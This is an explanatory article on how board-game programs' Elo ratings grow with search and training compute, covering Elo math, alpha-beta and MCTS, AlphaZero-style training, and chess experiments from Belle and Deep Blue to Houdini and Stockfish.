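# How playing strength in board games grows with computing power, and how training compute trades against thinking time

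## Ratings, search and the two places where compute can be spent

Programs that play board games generally get stronger with more computing power. Chess programmers began to measure the effect in the 1970s, and researchers have since measured it in Go, in Hex (a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board) and in smaller games such as Connect Four. Many newer programs learn by playing against themselves, and they use computing power, or compute, both in training and when searching for a move during a game. The two uses are partly interchangeable, so a well-trained program needs less search to match a poorly trained one. Researchers can measure how much training compute replaces a given amount of search compute, and some have applied the resulting numbers to language models that reason at length before they answer.

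### Elo ratings and playing strength

The usual unit of strength comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master whose system the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. A single Elo rating has no meaning on its own. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score of a game, where a win counts 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If player A is rated 1620 and player B 1500, the exponent is −120/400, or −0.3. Ten to that power is about 0.5, so A's expected score is 1/1.5, or about 2/3. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 10/11. The formula does not determine how many games are drawn. A player with an expected score of 0.75 may win three quarters of the games and lose the rest, or win half and draw half.

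Tournament chess uses a slightly different curve. The International Chess Federation's rules (FIDE, 2023) include a table that gives an expected score of .66 for a 120-point lead and .92 for a 400-point lead. Those values fit the bell curve that Elo first assumed, and the two curves differ too little to matter here.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has rated chess programs since 1984, considers matches between opponents more than 400 points apart meaningless because the results provide too little statistical information. A 2,000-point gap between a program and a beginner is therefore the sum of many smaller gaps between players of intermediate strength. Adding these gaps makes sense only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B will also beat the players B beats. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as an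 example where transitivity fails and ratings carry no information.

Behind Elo's formula stands a simpler model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player a positive number, gamma (γ), and sets A's expected score equal to A's share of the total:

E_A = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

A player with twice the opponent's gamma scores 2/3, and one with ten times the gamma scores 10/11. An Elo rating is gamma on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 × log10(γ), as Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Substituting γ = 10^(R/400) into the Bradley-Terry formula and dividing top and bottom by γ_A gives Elo's formula.

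This matters because in most experiments on compute, the rating rises by a fixed number of points, c, each time compute C grows tenfold.

R = c × log10(C) + constant

Dividing by 400 and raising ten to the result gives

γ = constant × C^(c/400)

A rating that rises with the logarithm of compute is therefore the same thing as playing strength that rises as a power of compute, with the exponent α = c/400. The expected score between two players who differ only in compute then depends on the ratio of their budgets and on nothing else:

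E_A = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

Neumann and Gros remark that power laws in games had sometimes gone unnoticed for this reason, since authors plotted Elo and saw a logarithm.

Some authors give the slope per doubling of compute and others per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so the points per tenfold increase are 3.32 times the points per doubling, provided the line is straight over that range.

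| Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold | Exponent α | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 166 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 70 | 233 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 332 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 120 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 150 | 498 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The rows are easy to confuse. Jones summarized the Hex results with the rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, but Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of roughly 1.3 from the same data.

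### How a search uses extra nodes

From any position a player has several legal moves, the opponent has several replies to each, and so on. These possibilities form a tree in which each position is a node and each move by one player is a ply. A typical chess position has very roughly 35 legal moves, so looking six plies ahead without shortcuts means examining about 1.8 billion final positions.

Classical chess programs cut this down with alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the answer. The program searches to a chosen depth, scores the positions there with an evaluation formula (material, king safety and the like), and passes the scores back up on the assumption that each side picks its best option. Suppose it has found that White's first candidate move leads to an even game. It then tries a second candidate, and the first Black reply it checks wins a knight. The second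 move is already worse than the first, whatever Black's other replies lead to, so the program can skip the remaining thirty-odd replies. Alpha and beta are the two running bounds, one for each side, that trigger these cuts.

How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With perfect ordering, the six-ply search needs about 86,000 final positions instead of 1.8 billion, and each further ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35). Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the node count. If every extra ply also added the same number of rating points, rating would rise with the logarithm of compute. For example, if each ply added 200 points (an invented figure) and multiplied the work by six, doubling the nodes would add 77 points. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee that every ply adds the same amount, so programmers had to play games to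 find out whether it does.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) has no fixed depth. It builds its tree one simulation at a time:

1. Start at the current position and walk down the tree, at each node choosing a move that has either scored well so far or had few visits.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it as a new node.
3. Estimate how good that position is. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game.
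4. Carry the estimate back up the path and update the average score of every move on it.

When the budget runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits. Extra nodes here mean more simulations. Most of these go to promising moves, so the tree grows deep in a few places and stays shallow elsewhere.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, puts a neural network inside this loop. The network has two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move before any search has taken place; the value estimates the result of the game from the position, and takes the place of the random playout in step 3. In step 1 the program picks the move with the highest

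Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P its policy probability, n the visits to the move, N the visits to the position and k a constant. A move with a high P gets attention early. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the measured results take over. The benefit is largest where there are many moves to choose from: in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which each turn ends with the rotation of a quarter of the board, a player can have up to 288 options, and a good policy spares the search most of them.

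Search also produces the training data. The network chooses better moves with search than alone, so the program uses search when it plays games against itself. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games, and the next round of games uses the improved network. Jones describes this as bootstrapping from random play to superhuman play without any human games.

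### Train-time and test-time compute

Train-time compute is all the operations performed to produce a system before anyone uses it. Test-time compute is the operations performed for one move or, in a language model, one answer.

For an AlphaZero-style agent both consist mainly of runs of the network. Neumann and Gros calculate train-time compute as

C = S × T × F × D

where S is the number of updates to the network, D the number of new positions from self-play per update, T the number of simulations per move and F the cost of running the network once. They leave out the updates themselves, because their agents ran the network about 2,000 times to generate data for every pass that adjusted its weights. The bill for training is thus almost entirely a bill for search, in games that the agent plays against itself.

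During play, the compute used for one move is roughly the number of nodes searched times F. F also appears in the sum for training compute, which often causes confusion. If a network takes twice as much compute to run, each move takes twice as much at the same node count, so two agents that each search 64 nodes may use very different amounts of compute. The distinction between training and playing compute hardly matters for a classical chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula, because nearly all of its compute goes into choosing moves.

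### Four curves

Discussions of compute and playing strength draw on four different graphs. Each plots a rating against compute, and their slopes can differ a good deal.

The engine-time curve shows how the strength of one finished program (an "engine" in computer chess) changes when it gets more time or a faster machine. SSDF's figure is of this type. In about 1995, it reported a gain of about 70 points per doubling of clock speed and said the same had held ten years earlier for much weaker machines. But clock speed is only a stand-in for compute. SSDF put the difference between its slower and faster 486 computers at 35 to 40 points, although the clock speed nominally doubled from 33 to 66 MHz.

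The historical curve plots the strength of each year's best engine against the hardware it ran on. Software improves over the same years, so the curve overstates the gain from hardware. Suppose that hardware speed doubles five times in a decade and a fixed program gains 70 points from each doubling, or 350 in all. If the best program at the end of the decade is rated 600 points above the best at the start, the historical curve will show a gain of 120 points per doubling, of which 50 come from better software.

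Jones trained about 200 Hex models of many sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. Each model's rating climbed in an S-shape and levelled off. The compute frontier joins the best rating that any model reached at each level of training compute, with search during play fixed at 64 nodes. It is steeper than the later part of any single training run. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, a network kept improving after it left the frontier, but by then a larger network would have been stronger for the same training compute.

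The network-search curve keeps one trained network fixed and varies the amount of search. Jones took snapshots trained on a 9×9 board and had each play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. At one node, the agent does effectively no search and relies on its policy alone.

Calculating how much search a given amount of training can replace requires both the training curve and the search curve, measured on the same rating scale. Suppose the frontier rises by *a* points per tenfold increase in train-time compute, and search adds *b* points per tenfold increase in test-time compute. If the two effects simply add, an agent with ten times the training can use 10^(*a*/*b*) times less test-time compute and keep its rating. With *a* = 400 and *b* = 300, that factor is about 22. A historical curve can't be used to estimate *a* because it also includes gains from programmers' work, and an engine-time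 curve can't because it doesn't vary training compute.

### Ratings from different pools

Adding 500 points to every rating in a group of players changes none of the predicted results. The zero point is therefore a convention that each pool of players sets separately, and the chess server Lichess warns that ratings from different pools would not be comparable even if every pool used the same rating system. FIDE calls its own scale "an arbitrary one" and treats anyone who drops below 1400 as unrated, so an administrative rule sets the bottom of the published human range.

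It is harder to match engine ratings to human ones. SSDF anchored its list with several hundred tournament games between computers and Swedish players, and noted that American ratings ran about 150 points higher than Swedish ones. In about 1995 it was confident that a program would earn roughly the same rating against Swedish humans as it had on the list. The Chessprogramming wiki records that SSDF had already lowered the list six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total. SSDF lowered it by another 100 points in 2000 because the top ratings were too high relative to those of human players.

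The ratings of agents trained by self-play have no link to human ratings unless someone arranges one. Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero, which was possible because the program MoHex plays perfect Hex on boards up to 9×9. Chess has no such fixed point. Adam Hair raised the idea of setting the rating of the top engine on CCRL, another large list of engine ratings, to zero. In *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, michiguel objected that reference points need to be as stable as possible, and the top engine keeps changing.

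Shifting a rating scale's zero point doesn't change the slope, but uneven spacing along the scale does. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, a forum thread from 2020, the engine developer Larry Kaufman noted that CCRL and a similar list, CEGT, agreed near 3500 but differed by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributed this to the different software the two groups use to compute ratings. Computer Chess Index (2026), a small project that enters the same programs in its own pool and on Lichess, found a larger discrepancy, with a gap of 100 points on its own scale corresponding to only about 55 on Lichess. Its straight-line fit is rough (it misses a program that plays random moves by more than 300 points), and the project has not adopted it for calibration. Still, if that ratio held, an engine that gained 70 points per doubling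 of compute in one pool would gain 38 in the other, with no change in how it played. Self-play ratings can also stretch the scale, because games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate progress.

Any figure for Elo per doubling therefore depends on the pool of players used to measure it. The exchange rate between training and search depends less on the pool, because a and b come from the same pool, and stretching the scale evenly multiplies both by the same factor and leaves a/b unchanged.

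## The first chess measurements, from the 1970s to Deep Blue

In the 1970s, a faster computer was the surest way to get a stronger chess program. In about 1976 the top program, Chess 4.5, played like a strong amateur on a Cyber 176 supercomputer. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that it was more than a full class weaker on its regular machine, which was ten times slower. A class in the American rating system covers 200 points, so running ten times faster made Chess 4.5 at least 200 points stronger.

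### Newborn's rule

In 1978, Jim Gillogly and Monty Newborn independently published the first attempts to quantify how chess strength grows with computing power, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000). Gillogly plotted playing strength against what he called machine power, on a logarithmic scale. Newborn counted the positions that various programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament ratings. He suggested that a brute-force program (one that considers every legal move down to a chosen depth, except those cut by alpha-beta pruning) gains 100 rating points each time its speed doubles.

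Search depth comes in plies, so it was useful to convert the rule. If one more ply takes b times as many nodes, it takes log2(b) doublings of speed, and

gain per ply = gain per doubling × log2(b)

With b = 5.5, a ply takes 2.46 doublings. Newborn's 100 points per doubling then become 246 points per ply, usually rounded to 250.

If each extra ply multiplies the node count by b, a program that gains g points from every ply gains g / log2(b) points from every doubling of nodes, however deep it already searches. With a fixed time per move, the node count is proportional to speed, so a fixed gain per ply is equivalent to a fixed gain per doubling of speed, as long as b stays constant. But b has changed a great deal since the 1970s. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that newer shortcuts bring it below 2, so one more ply now takes less than one doubling of nodes. Points per ply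 from 1980 therefore can't be compared directly with points per ply today.

Newborn's data had another weakness. He compared different programs, and a program on a faster machine may also have had better programmers behind it.

### Belle against Belle

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories got around this problem by having a program play itself. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a special-purpose chess machine. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle began as a program that searched 200 positions per second and reached about 160,000 after its makers moved the work into custom hardware. Thompson set up versions of Belle that were identical except for search depth, so any difference in results had to come from depth or luck.

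The first experiment, published in 1982, covered depths of 3 to 8 plies. Each version played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper, for 100 games in all. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, a gap of about 241 Elo points, and the 4-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the 5-ply version, a gap of about 168. Heinz gives the average over all five steps as 246 points per ply, so the three deeper matches averaged about 274, with no sign that the gain per ply was shrinking.

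Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in 1983. Six versions, each searching to a different depth from 4 to 9 plies, played one another in 15 matches of 20 games. The average gain was 217 points per ply, or 1,085 points over the five steps from 4 to 9 plies, while Newborn's rule predicts about 1,230. Condon and Thompson found that the rule held from 4 to 6 plies and that ratings grew more slowly than predicted after that. They left any major conclusions to the reader.

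Newborn wrote in a 1997 book that Belle's gains fell below the straight line at a rating of about 2000. His own curve, drawn from the results of many programs, stayed almost straight until about 2500. Accounts of the Belle experiments disagree about where the bend begins. Heinz sees a slight hint of it from 6 plies, Regan puts it beyond 7, and Hsu and colleagues put it beyond 8.

Hsu and colleagues also thought the bend was a false alarm. Two later machines, Hitech and Deep Thought, searched faster than Belle and played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues suggested several possible reasons: Belle's design may not have suited greater speed, the later machines searched more selectively, and deep searches may need different chess knowledge. But these are all differences between programs. Each program could show diminishing returns while the best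 machines of successive years still lay on a straight line, because each new program started from a higher level.

Other programmers repeated Thompson's experiment. The table uses Heinz's summary of their results. Where an experimenter varied depth, the gain per doubling is converted from the gain per ply, assuming that each extra ply takes six times the work.

| Program | Year | What varied | Gain per ply | Gain per doubling | Games per match |
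|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 plies | 246 | 95 | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 plies | 217 | 84 | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | thinking time | – | 156 | 32 or more |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 plies | 195 | 75 | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 plies | 232 | 90 | 16 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | number of processors | – | 109 | 50 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3–9 plies | 228 | 88 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 plies | about 200 | 77 | 80 |

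Lotech was a version of Hitech with much of its chess knowledge removed, including everything about king safety. It gained more from each ply than Hitech did, perhaps because a deeper search finds some of the dangers that Hitech's evaluation formula already accounted for. TechMate, which ran on home computers, is an outlier at 156 points per doubling. Most of the other figures are somewhat above the 70 points that SSDF reported from games between different programs, which is consistent with the suspicion that self-play exaggerates differences in strength.

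### How much 20 games can show

The matches in these experiments were very short. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, Heinz calculates the standard error of that score as

s = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

Suppose the deeper version scores 15 out of 20. Then w is 0.75 and s is about 0.097. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.56 to 0.94. Converted to Elo, the gap between the two versions could be anything from about 40 to about 480 points. With the same score over 1,000 games, the interval would shrink to roughly 167 to 217 points. (The formula treats two draws as a win and a loss, so it overstates the uncertainty somewhat when many games are drawn.)

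Players of chess programs often underestimated how many games are needed to measure a difference in strength. In the Usenet post *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed that someone play a program against itself at increasing search depths, and guessed that 16 games per match would be enough for 95 percent confidence. Heinz replied that it takes at least 500 to 1,000 games, and that even a score of 70 to 75 percent in a 20-game match barely shows which player is better.

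The average gain in Thompson's first experiment is more reliable than the result of any single match. If the five matches were independent, the 95 percent margin on his average of 246 points per ply is about 85 points either way. That is precise enough to show that an extra ply helped Belle a lot, and later experiments gave similar averages. The data are too imprecise, though, to show whether the gain shrank as Belle searched deeper. By the same calculation, the gains measured in two neighbouring matches could differ by about 270 points by chance, and the decline that Condon and Thompson described was far smaller. Their second experiment had more games for each version, but Heinz found that its results were not statistically significant either. Firm evidence of diminishing returns came only with much longer matches, beginning with Heinz's own in 2000.

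### Thompson's forecast

Thompson nevertheless used his results to make a rough estimate that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title, although it might not win. He recalled this in a 2005 oral history, where he said that Belle searched 8 full plies and probably played at about 2300. He said the curve would level off eventually, but Belle was still on the steep part and he couldn't tell where the levelling would start.

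This forecast already allowed for some slowing in the gain per ply. Bobby Fischer's peak rating of 2785 was the highest any human had achieved by then. A program rated 2300 at 8 plies that gained 200 points per ply would have passed 2785 before reaching 11 plies. Reaching that rating at 12 or 13 plies takes only about 100 to 120 points per ply.

Each additional ply requires about six times the speed, so four more require about 1,300 times and five about 7,800 times. A machine like Belle would have needed to search between 200 million and 1.2 billion positions per second. Few people expected such speeds soon. Gillogly, writing as jim@RAND-UNIX (1981) in *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, estimated that the theoretical limit for his program TECH was about 13 plies. Reaching that depth would take some 400,000 parallel processors, and he recalled that the speed of light would have been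 a barrier to adding more.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, searched about 200 million positions per second. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives its basic search depth as about 12 plies. Thompson had been right about the depth and, by implication, the speed, but this was partly a coincidence, because Deep Blue did much more than a faster Belle would have. It followed forcing lines, such as series of checks and captures, to about 40 plies, and its evaluation formula contained far more chess knowledge than Belle's.

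### The planning rule behind Deep Blue

Deep Blue's designers began as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, where they built Deep Thought. In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. The designers assumed in their planning that each extra ply adds about 200 points and requires six times the speed, which works out to about 77 points per doubling of speed, or 257 per tenfold increase. They sometimes described the gain as close to 100 points per doubling, but they used the per-ply figure in their calculations.

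In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) applied the rule to a planned successor to Deep Thought that would be more than 1,000 times faster. A thousandfold speedup adds nearly 4 plies of search, or almost 800 rating points. They projected a rating of 3400 if the rule held, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought the machine might beat him as early as 1992.

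Hans Berliner and his colleagues, who built Hitech, drew the opposite conclusion in the same year. According to Regan, they argued that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gains, and that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-championship program in the foreseeable future.

By 1995 the Deep Blue team had calculated more carefully how fast a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. He had beaten Deep Thought in 1989, when his rating was roughly 350 points higher. He had also studied the machine's games beforehand, which the team counted as another 200 points, for a gap of 550. At 200 points per ply, closing the gap would take 3 plies. Each ply required six times the speed, so the machine would have to be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second, so its successor would need to search at least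 150 million.

Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine, provided a rough check of the rule. It searched 3 to 5 million positions per second, which by the rule should have added about 160 to 220 points. The designers judged it to be about 200 points weaker than Kasparov, so it had closed about 150 points of the original 350-point gap. Part of that gain came from new software and added chess knowledge, so speed alone may have added less than the rule predicted.

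The team designed its own chips to reach the target of 150 million. A general-purpose processor needed up to 40,000 instructions to process one position as Deep Blue did, while a single chess chip handled 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips, controlled by 30 processors. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first 4 plies, all 30 shared the next 4, and the chips searched the last 4. The software running on the processors examined less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so it could choose which lines to extend without slowing the machine.

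In theory the chips could together search about a billion positions per second, but they sustained only a fifth of that. This was also well below the billion *effective* positions per second in the 1995 plan, which had allowed for as many as 1,024 chips. Hsu writes that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead. By the planning rule, that speedup would have added about 77 to 155 rating points.

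It did so because of how earlier matches had gone. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, an international master of about the same playing strength who knew how to exploit computers' typical weaknesses. Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996, was tied after four games. Kasparov then found its weak points and won the last two easily. A rule based on identical programs playing each other does not account for an opponent who learns during the match. For the rematch, Hsu therefore prioritized the amount of adjustable chess knowledge on the chip over speed, and the team changed some of the settings between games.

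Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. Going from 700,000 to 200 million positions per second is worth about 630 points by the planning rule, 80 more than the 550 needed. The match score corresponds to a lead of 58 points, so the rule's estimate was surprisingly close. But six games are too few to confirm it, just as 20 games between two versions of Belle were too few.

Regan tried to get more information from the few available games by using a much later engine to rate individual moves. He estimates Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2850, plus or minus 190 points. His estimate for the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost, is higher, at 2915 plus or minus 200.

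## Chess engines beyond human strength, 1997 to 2026

By 2005, programs running on ordinary home computers played better than any human. Faster hardware also let programmers play thousands of short games in a few days, so they could measure the effect of extra computing power far more precisely than Thompson had. These larger matches showed that the gain from each doubling of speed falls as an engine gets more time to think. Under the rules of thumb from the Deep Blue era, this gain was constant.

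In 2000, Heinz published the first firm evidence that an extra ply of search helps less at greater depths. He had the commercial engine Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. In most games, one side searched one ply deeper than the other. Every match had at least 1,050 games. As the depth increased, the deeper-searching side won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses hardly changed. The decline was significant at the 95 percent level.

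### Houdini 3 and the falling gain per doubling

In 2013, Laskos ran the most detailed test of doubling, *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. He had the engine Houdini 3 play itself, with one side searching twice as many nodes per move. He started with 2,000 nodes against 4,000 and kept doubling both until the stronger side searched 16 million. The percentages in the table are for the side with more nodes.

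| Nodes per move | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 5,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 |
| 4,000 → 8,000 | 5,000 | 74% | 18% | 7% | 280 |
| 8,000 → 16,000 | 5,000 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 237 |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 4,999 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 208 |
| 32,000 → 64,000 | 4,997 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 |
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 4,995 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 156 |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 1,998 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 136 |
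| 256,000 → 512,000 | 1,996 | 45% | 47% | 8% | 134 |
| 512,000 → 1 million | 1,999 | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 |
| 1 → 2 million | 999 | 34% | 57% | 8% | 93 |
| 2 → 4 million | 999 | 31% | 61% | 9% | 79 |
| 4 → 8 million | 1,000 | 29% | 64% | 7% | 78 |
| 8 → 16 million | 1,000 | 26% | 67% | 7% | 68 |

The margins of error are roughly 8 to 14 points, far smaller than the drop from 303 to 68. As Heinz found with Fritz, wins turn into draws, and losses stay between 7 and 10 percent. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, replied to Laskos that such tests had always shown diminishing returns, but that the gain never reached zero at any practical speed.

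Laskos summed up the results in a rule of thumb. If the weaker side searches N nodes per move,

gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

At a million nodes, the natural logarithm ln N is 13.8 and the rule gives 95 points, against a measured 93. Adding up the gains over many doublings gives the rating itself:

R ≈ R_max − 26,100 / ln N

So under this rule the rating approaches a ceiling, R_max, but very slowly. Squaring the number of nodes only halves the remaining distance.

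Such a formula can be extended to estimate the rating of perfect play. Laskos used a more flexible curve and got 4,870 on the CCRL scale, about 1,700 points above Houdini 3 at that list's slower time control. Another forum member added up the gains from the simpler rule and got only 4,540 to 4,590. Laskos answered that the simple rule breaks down at very large node counts, but his own estimate fell to 4,810 when he added the 13th doubling. In *Doubling of time control*, a later discussion of the engine Komodo, he guessed that further doublings would bring no gain at 3,700 to 3,800, because nearly every game Komodo played against itself would be a draw by then. These estimates differ by more than a thousand points, so the ceiling can't be determined from the games played so far.

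### Stockfish 8 and other engines

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) ran a similar test on Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the open-source engine that has dominated computer chess in recent years. He started at 17.5 million nodes per move, where he put the engine's CCRL rating at 3302, and halved its thinking time twelve times. The node counts are close to those of the Houdini experiment, so the table shows both.

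| Nodes per move (Stockfish 8) | Rating after doubling | Gain, Stockfish 8 | Gain, Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 → 8,500 | 2238 | 335 | 280 |
| 8,500 → 17,100 | 2439 | 201 | 237 |
| 17,100 → 34,100 | 2716 | 277 | 208 |
| 34,100 → 68,300 | 2802 | 86 | 179 |
| 68,300 → 136,500 | 2977 | 175 | 156 |
| 136,500 → 273,000 | 3030 | 53 | 136 |
| 273,000 → 546,000 | 3097 | 67 | 134 |
| 546,000 → 1.1 million | 3205 | 108 | 115 |
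| 1.1 → 2.2 million | 3240 | 35 | 93 |
| 2.2 → 4.4 million | 3268 | 28 | 79 |
| 4.4 → 8.7 million | 3288 | 20 | 78 |
| 8.7 → 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 | 68 |

The Stockfish figures follow the same overall trend but vary a good deal. Hippke played only 100 games per match at the higher node counts. If 60 percent of those games were draws, each figure has a margin of error of about 43 points either way, so a gain of 14 can't be distinguished from a gain of 35. The average of the top four steps, 24 points, is more reliable, with a margin of about 20.

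He played 1,000 games per match at the lower node counts, too many for chance to explain a sequence like 277, 86 and 175. A possible cause is that he limited the engine by time instead of by node count. A move at the lowest node count would have lasted about half a millisecond on his machine, so small timing errors could have had a large effect.

Other tests found a gentler decline. *Experiments*, a collection of articles on the website of the chess program Rebel, reports matches between two copies of Stockfish 9, one with twice as much time as the other. Doubling the time added 109 points at 40 moves in 15 seconds and 45 points at 40 moves in 20 minutes. The slowest matches had few games, but the three longest time controls together (400 games) give a gain of about 49 points, plus or minus 20. In a test by search depth on the same page, each extra ply added an average of 28 points between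 depths 24 and 30. A later Stockfish version needs only about 1.5 times as many nodes for each extra ply at high depths. By that factor, 28 points per ply is about 48 points per doubling, which agrees with the timed matches.

The gain also depends on the engine. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that Komodo 9.3 gained 144, 133 and 112 points from successive doublings of thinking time, starting from games of 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* quotes 107 points for an earlier Komodo going from half a second to one second per move, and 81 going from two seconds to four. The contributor who quoted those figures also tested the engine Gaviota, whose gain settled at about 125 points per doubling. He concluded that some commercial programs reach diminishing returns sooner.

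### How many nodes match a human

These experiments compare an engine with itself, so they don't show where human players fall on the curve. In *The Impact of Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013), Diogo Ferreira related the search depth of Houdini 1.5a to human ratings. He estimated that each extra ply added about 66 points and that the engine played at about 2900 with a 20-ply search. The Deep Blue team had expected 200 points per ply, but a modern engine needs far fewer extra nodes to search one ply deeper.

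*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (Meloni, 2021) measured playing strength at different numbers of nodes per move, from 1 to 256 million. Meloni anchored the results to an older engine, Fruit 2.2.1, which SSDF had rated at 2830 on a 1200 MHz computer. He shortened Fruit's thinking time to allow for his faster machine, then played it against Stockfish 13 at various node limits. When the two were too unequal, he played Stockfish against itself instead. He ran more than 110,000 games in all, but only a few hundred at 256 million nodes.

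Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit, which played roughly at the level of a world champion, and fewer than 1,000 to beat an average club player. Deep Blue searched 200 million nodes per second, or about 36 billion per move at three minutes per move. Meloni's comparison of the two engines mistakenly uses 200 million as Deep Blue's nodes per move.

He also tested Stockfish without NNUE, the small neural network that has evaluated its positions since 2020. At high node counts, the older hand-written evaluation needed 16 times as many nodes (four doublings) to reach the same rating. At 64 million nodes it was about 100 points weaker, so each doubling was worth only about 25 points at that level. Below about 800 nodes, the network brought no advantage.

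The curve for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, begins much higher. With one node per move, it played from its policy alone and scored above 2200, the level of a human master. With 100 nodes it reached about 3000, a gain of 800 points over 6.6 doublings, or about 120 points per doubling. The curve began to flatten beyond 10,000 nodes, and Meloni's hardware limited the test to 100,000. He estimates that Leela's search is about a thousand times slower than Stockfish's, so each Leela node takes far more compute.

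### Why the gain shrinks

An engine that already finds the best move can't improve by searching longer. Most experts believe that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, so as both sides approach perfect play, the one with less time makes fewer losing mistakes and more games end in draws. The gain from longer searches must eventually shrink in any game with a finite number of positions. But this reasoning doesn't determine how quickly the gain should fall, or whether engines are close enough to perfect play for the limit to matter.

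Draws also shrink rating gaps by simple arithmetic. Suppose a share d of the games ends in draws and the stronger side wins a share p of the others. Its score is then

E = 1/2 + (1 − d) × (p − 1/2)

The more draws there are, the closer E moves to one half, even if p stays the same. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5 percent corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, its lead would be about 390 points.

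Applied to Houdini's results, the formula attributes most of the decline at higher node counts to draws. Between the doubling from 128,000 nodes and the one from 8 million, the gain halved from 136 to 68 points, but the stronger side's share of decisive games fell only from 82 to 79 percent. If draws had stayed at 43 percent, the last doubling would have added about 122 points. At the lowest node counts, that share fell more, from 92 percent at the first step to 84 percent at the sixth.

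So at high node counts, the extra nodes still helped Houdini win most of the decisive games, but more and more games were drawn. An Elo rating can't show whether an engine has stopped finding better moves or still finds them without changing the result.

Engine testers try to get around this with unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage, and play each opening twice with colours reversed. A stronger engine may win with the better side and hold a draw with the worse one. If the better side wins both games, the engines split the points, so testers often count pairs of games rather than single games. According to the Stockfish project, such openings can greatly reduce the draw rate and widen rating differences. An experimenter can get a larger gain per doubling from the same engine by choosing sharper openings, so figures from different opening sets aren't comparable.

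Some programmers explain the decline by how often an engine changes its choice of move. In Blass's thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), Chris Whittington argued that these changes become rarer per unit of time as a search gets deeper, so the potential gain must fall towards zero. Hyatt and Newborn had measured these changes in *Crafty Goes Deep* (1997) by having Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. At the last ply, its preferred move still changed in about one position in six. Heinz repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought.

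Changes of move become rarer per second, as Whittington says, because each ply takes longer than the one before. But if each ply multiplies the time by a similar factor, a steady rate of changes per ply is also a steady rate per doubling. Crafty's results therefore don't explain why the gain per doubling falls, unless the later changes matter less. That is plausible, since an engine may well replace one good move with another that is just as good.

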